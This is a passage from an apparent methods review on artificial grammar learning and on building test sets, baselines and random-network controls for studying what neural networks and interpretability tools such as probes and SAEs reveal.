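Knowlton and Squire (1996) then applied the method to the rule in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*, testing 18 healthy people and 11 patients with amnesia. In their first experiment, participants saw 23 training strings one at a time, twice each, and wrote each one down from memory. They then judged 32 new strings, half of them grammatical. Within each half, eight strings had high chunk strength and eight had low. Average chunk strength was 7.2 for the grammatical strings and 7.0 for the ungrammatical ones, so a learner who relied only on chunk strength would have accepted about as many ungrammatical strings as grammatical ones.

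| Test strings (8 of each) | Mean chunk strength | Accepted by healthy people | Accepted by patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, high | 8.6 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Grammatical, low | 5.8 | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Ungrammatical, high | 8.6 | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Ungrammatical, low | 5.4 | 28.1% | 30.7% |

Overall, the healthy participants accepted 63.5% of the grammatical strings and 41.5% of the ungrammatical ones, and 59.7% of the strings with high chunk strength and 45.3% of those with low. Expressed as correlations, the effects of grammaticality (0.50) and chunk strength (0.39) did not differ significantly. The patients showed the same pattern, although in a later experiment they were much worse than healthy people at recognising the chunks they had seen. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn both the rules and the chunks, and that neither kind of learning depends on conscious memory.

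The four rows are more informative than the averages. An ordinary grammar test is like comparing the first row with the last, because ungrammatical strings usually have low chunk strength. In that comparison, the gap was 36.5 percentage points, so healthy people seemed to know the grammar well. In the second and third rows, where the rule and the shortcut gave opposite answers, the gap was only 7.6 points.

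The type of error also mattered. Healthy people accepted 60.0% of the high-strength ungrammatical strings whose only fault was a legal chunk in the wrong place, almost the same share as for grammatical strings. They accepted 42.6% of those with an illegal chunk. Each figure comes from only a few strings, but the difference agrees with Perruchet and Pacteau's finding that people are poor at noticing misplaced pairs.

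### What the balanced test left out

Because the pair score is an average, a string can score high even if one of its pairs never occurred in training. MSVV scores higher than MVRXR, for example, but contains the new pair VV. A learner who rejects every string with a new pair would judge both correctly without knowing any grammar. Kinder and Assmann (2000), in *Learning artificial grammars*, raised this problem with Knowlton and Squire's test, whose grammatical and ungrammatical strings differed in the number of entirely new chunks.

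Meulemans and Van der Linden (1997) controlled for new chunks and still concluded that people had learned rules. Johnstone and Shanks (1999) found that the grammatical strings in those materials contained more chunks in the same positions as in training than the ungrammatical ones did. They analysed people's answers and found that people had mainly used information about chunks in new positions.

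Because each balanced test had turned out to leave some other feature unbalanced, Johnstone and Shanks measured many features at once, and Kinder and Assmann adopted their method. It fits an equation to each participant's answers:

answer = b₀ + b₁ × (chunk strength) + b₂ × (new chunks) + … + bₖ × (grammatical or not)

The coefficients, averaged over participants, show how much each feature contributed with the others held constant. If the last coefficient is still clearly above zero, people used either the rule or some feature that the researchers left out. Kinder and Assmann gave Knowlton and Squire's strings to 20 students. In this and a second experiment, they found that people used knowledge of single letters and larger fragments, but found no evidence of rule knowledge.

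The students also rated their confidence. If people either detect a broken rule or guess, a graph of how often they accept grammatical strings against how often they accept ungrammatical ones, plotted at each level of confidence, should be a straight line. If they judge by a graded feeling of familiarity, it should be a curve. The results fitted the familiarity account. This argument is weaker than the first, because people might apply a rule with more confidence to some strings than to others. The regression could also miss a small effect of the rule, because it used 32 test strings and features that tend to occur together. Still, the regression removes the main reason for believing that Knowlton and Squire's participants had learned rules.

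People might learn more of the grammar if they had longer to study it. In *Implicit structured sequence learning*, Folia and Petersson (2014) had 32 students retype 100 grammatical strings on each of five days, without telling them that there were rules. The students then said which new strings they liked, choosing 62% of the grammatical strings with low chunk strength and 41% of the ungrammatical ones with high chunk strength. This gap was 21 points, compared with 7.6 for Knowlton and Squire's healthy participants. Before the training, the students had slightly preferred the ungrammatical strings in the same comparison.

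Folia and Petersson had matched chunk strength at the ends of the strings as well as overall, so familiar beginnings and endings probably do not explain the result. But they made the ungrammatical strings by switching letters in two interior positions, which can create new chunks or put familiar ones in new places. The gap is therefore good evidence that the students had learned more than average chunk strength, but weaker evidence that they had learned the grammar.

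### Nested strings and simpler cues

The same difficulty affected a prominent claim about what only humans can learn. In 2004, Fitch and Hauser compared human adults with cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. They used two classes of syllables, A and B, spoken by different voices. A finite-state grammar alternated the classes, as in ABAB, and a context-free or "phrase-structure" grammar put all the As first, as in AABB. *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments* (Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues, 2019) recounts that only the humans could tell the two kinds of string apart after hearing examples from the phrase-structure grammar.

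The sequence BA occurs in every ABAB string and in no AABB string, so a listener could tell them apart by that pair alone. A listener could also notice that the voice changes three times in ABAB and once in AABB. Neither cue involves nesting. Critics including Perruchet and Rey argued that the human participants might have used information other than the intended structure. A learner with no grasp of nesting could also have passed this test, so the monkeys' failure does not show that nesting was what they could not learn.

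A better test would include strings such as AAABB, which a learner can reject only by comparing the number of As and Bs. The learner could still pass this test by counting, without using nesting. To test for nesting, the designer has to pair each A with a specific B and check whether the learner notices when the partners are in the wrong order.

*Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* used a grammar of this kind. Each letter in the first half of a string has a partner, and the partners appear in reverse order in the second half, so PPN continues with HTT. To make an incorrect string, the researchers switched two different letters within one half. Counting letters doesn't help identify these strings, because each half still contains the same letters.

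Learners can still use one shortcut, which is to check only the two middle letters. In a correct string these are always partners, and in a four-letter string any such switch separates them. A learner who knows only the legal middle pairs can therefore reject every incorrect four-letter string and many of the longer ones. The shortcut fails in the study's other complex grammar, which repeats the partners in their original order, so that PPN continues with TTH and the middle letters need not be partners.

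Beckers and colleagues looked for problems like these across studies of several species in *What do animals learn in artificial grammar studies?* (2017). They identified several features that could lead a learner to accept the right strings without knowing the structure:

- The test string, or part of it, had already occurred in training.
- The test string began in the same way as the training strings.
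- The test string correlated with training strings when the researchers lined them up, even if the two shared no exact sequence.

Trotter and colleagues tried to measure how much such features matter. They gathered 78 studies with 3,559 human and animal subjects and calculated how far each result was from chance, in standard deviations. The average was 1.07. The effect was larger by 1.05 in studies that repeated some training items in the test. This appears to support the first item on Beckers and colleagues' list, but we can learn little from it about repetition in a typical experiment. Repetition made no detectable difference among adult humans, and the 5.0 it added among birds came from a single study.

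More surprisingly, effects for adults were larger by 0.58 in grammars with dependencies between separated elements, which have often proved hard to teach in individual studies. Grammars with dependencies between neighbours showed no such advantage. The 0.58 difference had a p-value of 0.027, but the researchers tested nine features of the adult studies. If none of the nine had mattered and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still have been 37%.

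Trotter and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the data, and their keyword search missed both Reber's original study and Fitch and Hauser's. They present the analysis as a template for a fuller one. Treating the flaws of individual designs as differences to measure is useful, but comparing studies that differ in many ways at once cannot replace a test that deliberately varies one thing.

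### Building a test set for a network

Someone who tests a network can avoid most of these problems, because a program can write thousands of strings and the network can judge them all. The designer should start by listing the possible shortcuts. For letter strings, the list should include the first and last letters, length, letter counts, the frequency of chunks, new chunks, familiar chunks in new positions, and resemblance to a whole training string. The designer should also consider longer chunks than psychologists usually do, because a network can store far more fragments than a student who studies 20 strings for ten minutes.

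The next step is to score every candidate item on every shortcut. The table shows these scores for the strings from the earlier example and for MVX, which is ungrammatical because VX can only appear at the start of a string in this grammar.

| String | Grammatical | Chunk strength, pairs only | Chunk strength, pairs and triples | New pairs | Familiar pairs in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
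| VXSV | yes | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MVRXR | yes | 1.5 | 1.29 | 0 | 1 |
| VXX | no | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| MSVV | no | 1.67 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| MVX | no | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that rejects any string with a new pair gets the first four strings right and fails only on MVX. The most useful comparison in the table is between MVRXR and MVX. They have the same pair score, no new pairs and one familiar pair in a new position, so none of these three shortcuts can separate them. They still differ in length and in the score that includes triples, but a designer with more strings could match those as well.

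Once every string has its scores, the designer can balance a shortcut or cross it with the rule. Balancing gives the grammatical and ungrammatical strings the same shortcut scores, so the shortcut cannot help tell them apart. Matching strings one by one is safest, because groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Crossing includes grammatical and ungrammatical strings with both high and low shortcut scores, as Knowlton and Squire did, so it also measures how much the learner relies on the shortcut.

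Each two-level shortcut doubles the number of combinations. Five shortcuts and the rule give 64 combinations, so 30 strings for each would make 1,920. A network could judge them all quickly, but a small grammar may not have enough strings to fill every combination. A practical compromise is to cross the one or two most likely shortcuts and balance the rest. Having thousands of items would also give Kinder and Assmann's regression a much better chance of detecting a small effect of the rule.

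Length needs particular care when the learner is a language model. The probability of a whole string is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so longer strings tend to get lower probabilities whether or not they are grammatical. Perruchet and Pacteau matched their three kinds of string on length and the two ungrammatical kinds on the position of the error, and both precautions also suit tests of networks.

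### Models that know only the shortcut

Even a careful list of shortcuts may omit some, and scoring each shortcut separately does not show how well a learner could do by combining them. The designer can measure that combined performance by building a model that can use only the shortcuts and giving it the same test.

Perruchet and Pacteau did this in their third experiment. After studying the grammatical strings, 58 more students rated each of the 25 possible letter pairs on a six-point scale, from certainly absent to certainly present. The researchers then simulated the judgements of someone who rejects any string with an unrecognised pair. On the test strings from the first experiment, again excluding those with an illegal first letter, the simulation had a D of 18.9, compared with 17.2 for real participants.

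Reber objected that Perruchet and Pacteau had chosen the cut-off between recognised and unrecognised pairs to improve the fit. They replied that they had adjusted it to match how many strings people rejected, not how many they judged correctly. That is a fair answer, since a model can reject the right number of strings and still reject the wrong ones. But the simulation could only cover strings on which pairs are informative, because it could not detect a legal pair in the wrong place. People had a D of 7.0 on strings with misplaced pairs, so the model did not capture some of what they knew.

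For a network, the simplest equivalent is a model that predicts each symbol from the previous one, two or three symbols, using counts from the same training data. If this counting model does as well on the test as the network, the network's score is no evidence that it learned the rule. If the network does better, the designer should compare the two models' results on individual strings. A network that succeeds and fails on mostly the same strings as the counting model is probably using a similar method, even if its total score is a little higher.

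The comparison model must be unable to learn the rule. Kinder and Assmann supported their conclusions with simulations of a connectionist network, and they class simple recurrent networks as learners of surface similarity. But Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already trained a simple recurrent network to recognise its grammar perfectly. If a recurrent network matches the behaviour of the learner under test, both may have learned the shortcut or both may have learned the rule. A model with a fixed window of two symbols avoids this ambiguity if the grammar requires a longer memory, because the model then cannot learn the rule.

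### Overlap between training and test strings

The crudest shortcut is to memorize the test strings. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* notes that earlier simulations of grammar learning sometimes had significant overlap between their training and test sets. It also reports that most of those studies trained their networks on thousands of strings, and several early ones on 60,000, counting repeats. The 2020 study trained its own networks on 500 strings, about as many as its human participants saw, and tested them on 200 new ones.

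Small grammars make overlap between training and test strings almost unavoidable unless the designer prevents it. Folia and Petersson's grammar, for example, gave them 569 grammatical strings of 5 to 12 letters. Suppose a designer draws training strings at random from a set of that size, with every string equally likely. After 500 draws, about 58% of the set will have appeared at least once, so more than half of a random test set would repeat training strings. After 60,000 draws, each string will have appeared about 105 times on average, and a network could get a perfect score by memorising the list.

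The remedy is to choose the test strings first and remove them from the generator's output before training. Removing them slightly changes the true probabilities, so the designer should calculate the best possible score from the new ones. For example, if the removed strings had a total probability of 1%, each remaining string becomes about 1% more probable.

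## Controls: untrained learners, random networks and prior knowledge

A score needs a baseline, even on a carefully balanced test. Most grammar researchers used 50%, the score expected from guessing, and assumed that people who had never seen the training strings would score the same.

### Untrained people who beat chance

Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found only a few studies that checked this assumption. Dulany and colleagues' untrained students got 56% right. An untrained group in one of Redington and Chater's own experiments got 57%, and the psychologist Zoltán Dienes told them of another that reached 60%. Other untrained groups scored close to 50%. These differences are large for this field, where people who study strings in one set of letters and are tested in another typically score between 55% and 60%.

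Dulany's explanation was that some test strings, such as MTV and MTM (the initials of the actress Mary Tyler Moore), were already familiar. This can't account for much, because the standard test has 50 strings. If everyone accepted MTV, rather than half of them, the average score would rise by one percentage point. MTM is ungrammatical in the list that Redington and Chater print, which has S in place of T, so accepting it would lower the score.

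Redington and Chater suggested that people learn during the test itself. Most ungrammatical strings differ only slightly from grammatical ones, so people gradually get a sense of what a typical string looks like. In the standard test, which Perruchet and Pacteau also used, eight ungrammatical strings have an illegal first letter. Someone who rejected those eight and guessed on the other 42 would average 58% correct. Six of those eight were among the ten ungrammatical strings that Redington and Chater's untrained group rejected most easily.

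Later evidence makes learning during the test unlikely as a general explanation of untrained groups' scores. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) gathered the scores of 16 untrained groups. The scores ranged from 45% to 60% but averaged 50.4%, which is about chance, whereas such learning should have raised the average above chance. Reber and Perruchet argued that untrained people judge strings by general features, such as repeated letters, which happen to help on some tests and hurt on others.

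Their first experiment tested 60 students on the same grammar, written in one of two sets of letters. Untrained students scored 51.3% with letters common in French and 44.6% with rarer ones, although the effect of letter frequency fell just short of significance. Trained students scored 56.2% and 55.6% respectively, and no longer relied on the general features.

This makes it risky to measure learning by subtracting the untrained score from the trained one. If both groups score 60%, the difference is zero, but the trained group may have replaced a lucky preference with real knowledge of the grammar. If the trained group scores 50% and the untrained group 40%, the trained group may only have dropped an unhelpful preference. Reber and Perruchet recommend a control group that studies randomised strings. In their second experiment, such a group had weaker preferences than an untrained one.

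Dienes and Altmann (2003) replied that a difference between trained and untrained groups is evidence of learning even if the preferences change. Perruchet and Reber (2003), in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*, answered with an invented counterexample. The dispute is partly about what counts as learning. A reliable difference between the groups shows that training changed people's judgements, but it doesn't show that they learned anything about the grammar.

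Redington and Chater's remedy was a crossover design. One group studies strings from grammar A, another studies strings from grammar B, and both judge the same mixture of the two. A string that is attractive for some unrelated reason then raises one group's score and lowers the other's. They would add an untrained group, in case the two kinds of string are easy to tell apart, and give each person a different random selection of strings, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd items. However, it may be hard to find two grammars whose strings differ as subtly as ordinary grammatical and ungrammatical ones do. The design is easy to apply to networks, because the researcher only has to train a second one.

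### Changing the symbols

A changed-symbol test keeps the grammar and replaces the letters. BDCCCB has the same structure as MTVVVM but shares no letters with it, so remembering letter pairs seems useless. Many psychologists therefore took success on such tests as proof that people had learned abstract rules.

The effect is small but probably real, since Redington and Chater found it in a few well-controlled studies. In one by St. John and Shanks, trained people scored 59% with new letters and untrained people scored 51%. In a study by Altmann, Dienes and Goode, people who had studied letter strings scored 56% when they judged sequences of musical tones, compared with 49% for an untrained group.

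Redington and Chater then showed that a learner without stored abstract rules could do as well. Their model stores the three-letter pieces of the training strings and, in some versions, which pieces begin or end a string. When it gets a string in new letters, it looks for a one-to-one matching of new letters to old ones that turns every three-letter piece of the string into a stored piece. If it finds such a matching, it accepts the string.

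The method is easiest to follow with pairs of letters. Suppose the model has stored only VX and XV. It accepts BFBF because substituting V for B and X for F gives VXVX, which contains only stored pairs. It rejects BFFB because any substitution turns FF into a doubled letter, and neither stored pair is a doubled letter.

On St. John and Shanks's strings, the three-letter models scored between 68% and 72%, compared with 59% for people, while models that stored only pairs scored 50%. People beat the three-letter models in one of Altmann and colleagues' experiments, where people scored 65% and the models scored at most 59%. But the models had a harder task, because they had to find a new matching for every string, while people had the same matching throughout.

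A fixed matching can be surprisingly easy to work out. Suppose someone remembers only that training strings began with MS, MV or VX, and the test begins with JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ:

- J comes before two different letters, D and B, so J is M.
- B follows J and also begins a string, so B is V.
- F follows B at the start of a string, so F is X.
- D is the other letter that can follow J, so D is S.
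- H is the only letter left, so H is R.

After three strings, this person can translate the rest of the test into the old letters and rely on ordinary fragment memory. Giving every string a new matching prevents this, but some shortcuts still work. For example, no string in the standard grammar begins with a doubled letter, and someone who rejects every string that does and accepts the rest scores 58%.

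Tunney (1999), in *Artificial Grammar Learning and the Transfer of Sequential Dependencies*, ran 17 experiments on what people carry over to new symbols. Two failed to replicate the basic effect. In another, people showed no sign of carry-over when the grammatical and ungrammatical strings did not differ in their first symbols or patterns of repetition. People could sometimes carry over links between different symbols, but did not when the language also contained repetitions.

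Success on a changed-symbol test still shows that the learner can relate strings by their structure, even when the symbols are new. But the learner may do this only when the test requires it, without having formed an abstract rule during training. Redington and Chater suggest using tasks that give people no reason to look for rules during the test, such as asking which strings they have seen before. With a network, the researcher can check whether training strings with the same structure have similar activations before the network sees any new symbols.

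A network may also fail the test even if it knows the rule, because the embedding of each new symbol, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, starts out random. The researcher can train the new embeddings and leave the rest of the network unchanged, but this may teach the network something new. In 2024, Zhong and Andreas found that transformers with random weights could, surprisingly, carry out algorithms when only their embeddings had been trained. The researcher should therefore try the same retraining on a random network.

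### Interpreting networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is the closest equivalent of an untrained person. It has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing. If a tool produces similar findings for both networks, those findings are not evidence of what the trained network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. They tested thousands of locations in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotional content of the photographs.

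The paper describes similar results for almost every kind of interpretability tool, including probes, SAEs and methods for finding circuits. In a simple example using a randomised version of the language model BERT and 300 film reviews, several features of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but it doesn't help when the probe scores well above chance and no better than it would on another random network.

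For those cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher applies the same tool to B random networks and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

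- **Sentiment in BERT:** Probes on every layer of the trained model were far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random models.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random models.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m:** Here the random models kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and after the random layers it still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

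The sentiment result shows that comparing a probe with guessing can greatly exaggerate what the probe has found. It doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in a similar way on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In some versions, they replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In a separate control, they kept the trained model but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word was represented differently every time.

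They scored the SAEs by automated interpretation. A language model reads texts that activate one of the SAE's directions, describes what they have in common, and then uses the description to judge which words in other examples activate the direction. If its judgments are accurate, the direction counts as interpretable.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in smaller models. Features in the random models usually responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "tasks", while the trained model's later layers also had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. The average score didn't reflect this difference, because features for single words are easy to describe.

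### Structure that comes from the input

Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE's description of a random network may be correct. The direction for "trainers" does respond to that word. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't necessarily destroy the information in it.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features, with directions in the table D, strengths in the list z, and some noise:

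x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Wx is still a sum of the same few features as x, with the same strengths but different directions. An SAE that can recover the features from x may therefore be able to recover them from Wx. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues ran small simulations which suggest that these steps can add sparse structure of their own. When they fed Gaussian noise through a random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real features.

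A tool may correctly find a feature in a random network, even though the network did not learn it. It is therefore more useful to measure how much the trained network improves on the random one. This comparison measures what the later layers add if the random network keeps the trained embeddings, and what the whole network learned if the embeddings are random too.

The amount of structure in the input depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a rare concept in language often has its own rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. *The Dead Salmons* recommends adding tasks whose answers can't be read directly from the input symbols. Synthetic worlds are well suited to such tasks. In the two-state process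 described earlier, for example, the correct belief depends on how many 1s have followed the last 0, which can't be read from the current symbol.

### Explanations as estimates

Random networks are a low bar, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

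L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher should report this error with its uncertainty, and compare the explanation with explicit alternatives.

Sometimes several explanations have the same error. The paper's example is a network in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one containing only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both.

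The designer of a small synthetic network knows which interventions will separate the candidates, but finding them in a large network is an open problem, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit. A random-network control is not enough, since both wrong circuits would easily pass it.

### Controls for the tool itself

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity:

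selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have memorised the words. The control can detect this only if each word's label stays fixed. If the labels changed at random with every occurrence, even a probe that had memorised every training example would fail on new ones.

Korznikov and colleagues made a similar check on SAEs by randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the language model intact. Some of their baseline SAEs had fixed random directions. Others had fixed random rules for when each direction became active, apart from a trainable threshold. In a third kind, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for probing (0.72) and 0.73 for using the SAE to edit the model's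 behaviour (0.72).

The third kind is only partly random. Its directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Within this limit, a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so good results from this baseline might reflect some learning. The two fully frozen kinds are a cleaner test of whether a score depends on what the SAE learned.

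### What the learner already knew

Unlike a random network, a human participant always brings prior knowledge to a task. In *Linguistic entrenchment*, Siegelman, Bogaerts and colleagues studied how people's native language affects their learning of artificial ones. In tasks with shapes or non-verbal sounds, people who did well on one item tended to do well on the others. This was much less true of tasks with spoken syllables, where performance on an item depended partly on how closely it resembled the participants' native language. Someone's score on an artificial language may therefore depend on its resemblance to their native language as well as on their ability to learn.

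In *Close encounters of the word kind* (2023), knowledge of German helped people pick out invented words faster and more accurately when the words followed German sound patterns. *Knowledge of Statistics or Statistical Learning?* found that readers judged strings partly by letter-pair frequencies that the task had not reinforced, and suggests that they may have relied on existing knowledge without learning the new regularities.

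The problem is greater for a pretrained language model, which has read far more than any person and may have read about the experiment. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three classic artificial-language experiments on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models saw the examples in their prompts, so their weights did not change.

In the first experiment, learners studied plurals for nine invented nouns. In one condition, five nouns took the regular ending -ka and four were exceptions. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. The table shows how often each group used -ka for new nouns.

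| Learner | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Like the adults, o3-mini used the ending about as often as it had appeared in the examples. GPT-4o was more like the children in that it used the ending much less when most nouns were exceptions. Ma and Xu counted each of 15 runs per condition as a participant, but the runs used only three orderings of the examples. GPT-4o ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so its results are less certain than results from 15 independent participants would be.

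In the second experiment, the learners had to judge whether sentences followed a small invented grammar. People improved during the test, but the models did not. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences, while o3-mini rejected nearly everything. Many o3-mini outputs described rejecting any sentence that didn't exactly match an example. The invented words came from a study published in 1988, and one of them, *kicey*, also appears in Gómez's experiment, so they may have been in the models' training data. Researchers who repeat such tests should invent new words and also run the test without the examples as a baseline.

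### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

A designer who trains a network from scratch knows all of its training data and can use the same network before training as a control. If Kallini and colleagues had started with a model already trained on English, English would have had an advantage over its scrambled versions.

Fine-tuning an existing model produces a more realistic model than training a small network from scratch, but some of what a tool finds may predate the fine-tuning. The natural control is the same model before fine-tuning. Subtracting its score from the fine-tuned model's score raises the problem that Reber and Perruchet found in people, because fine-tuning may replace an existing tendency that happened to give the right answers. Comparing the two models' answers and activations on individual test items is safer. A second copy, fine-tuned on a scrambled version of the data,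 helps separate the effect of the rule from the effect of extra training on the same symbols.

Training from scratch is usually better for a first test because it gives more control. Fine-tuning is more useful when the rule or behaviour requires abilities that a small network would not learn.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Untrained learner takes the same test | The strings are easy to tell apart without training |
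| Learner studies randomised strings | Practice or familiarity with the symbols explains the score |
| Two groups learn different grammars and take the same test | One kind of string is simply more attractive |
| New symbols, with a new matching for each string | The learner can only recognise symbols it has seen |
| Network with all weights random | The finding comes from the architecture or the input |
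| Random network with trained embeddings | The finding was already present in the embeddings |
| Fresh noise in place of each word | The score is high even when words have no consistent representation |
| Control task for a probe | The probe memorised the answers |
| SAE with frozen random parts | The score does not depend on what the SAE learned |
| Same model before fine-tuning | The model already had the knowledge or behaviour |
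| Same model fine-tuned on scrambled data | Any further training would have had the same effect |

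## Ground truth about the data and ground truth about the network

Good test items and controls can show that a network learned a rule from its training data, but they don't show how the network applies it. Many different sets of weights can give the same predictions.

### Four levels of truth

A designer may want to know the truth about four things. The two-state process described earlier, which never emits two 0s in a row, provides an example of each.

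| Level | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The data | A 0 never follows a 0 | Read the generator |
| The best possible predictor | After a 0 and a single 1, the probability of a 0 is 1/4 | Calculate it from the generator |
| The network's behaviour | The network gives 1/4, or perhaps 1/3 | Test it on many strings, including unusual ones |
| The network's mechanism | The network counts 1s, updates a belief or looks up an answer | Change its activations and compare the results with what each mechanism predicts |

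At least three mechanisms give the right probability after n ones. The network could count the ones and calculate n/(2(n+1)). It could keep a belief b, update it to 1/(2 − b) after every 1, and halve it to get the prediction. Or it could store the answer for every count that occurs in training. The stored table fails on runs of ones longer than those in training, so a behavioural test can detect it. Counting and belief updating give the same predictions on every string, so they can only be distinguished by examining the network's internals.

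Even the ground truth about the data is not unique, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same stream. A designer who writes a generator with five states when three would produce the same stream should not expect a network to represent all five.

### Belief states in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) had the best-known success in inferring a network's internal structure from the process that generated its training data. They trained a four-layer transformer on strings of up to ten letters from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the resulting state's letter with probability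 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. An observer who knows nothing about the state starts at the centre. Seeing an A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and then seeing a B moves it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The generator determines this pattern, so the researchers knew what to look for before they examined the inside of the network.

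They recorded the 64 activations in the last layer for every possible string and fitted a linear regression,

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of activations, b is the correct belief, and W and c are fitted numbers. The result reproduced the fractal, with a typical error of about 0.02. It held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the strings and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the regression put every string near the centre of the triangle. That is what we should expect, since fewer than 200 fitted numbers cannot place tens of thousands of strings by luck. The fit also improved during training.

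Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. With these settings,

P(next letter is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in A's state)

and the same holds for B and C. The beliefs are just the next-letter probabilities on a different scale, so this regression can't tell whether the network represents hidden states or only its own next prediction.

The second process, RRXOR, is more informative. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. A predictor can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities but different predictions further ahead. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) better than they matched the distances between next-bit probabilities (0.31). But the regression only worked on the activations of all layers combined,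 which gave it several times as many numbers to fit with as a single layer would.

Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear map of beliefs, though training tends to produce one. The researchers also had not tested whether the network carries out anything like Bayes' rule.

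### From the map to the mechanism

Bayes' rule updates a belief one letter at a time. A transformer's attention, the operation that collects information from earlier positions, handles all the letters at once. It adds up a contribution from each letter, multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the closest thing to Bayes' rule that one layer of attention could do:

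approximate belief = π + sum over letters of [P(state now | that letter alone) − π]

π is the belief before any letter is seen. The formula treats each letter as separate evidence and ignores how the letters combine. In Mess3, a letter's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and a letter three steps back counts about a sixth as much as the current one.

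In trained one-layer transformers, the attention weights shrank at this rate. The activations just after attention formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which differs from the fractal of the true beliefs. The rest of the layer then transformed it into nearly the same shape as the true beliefs.

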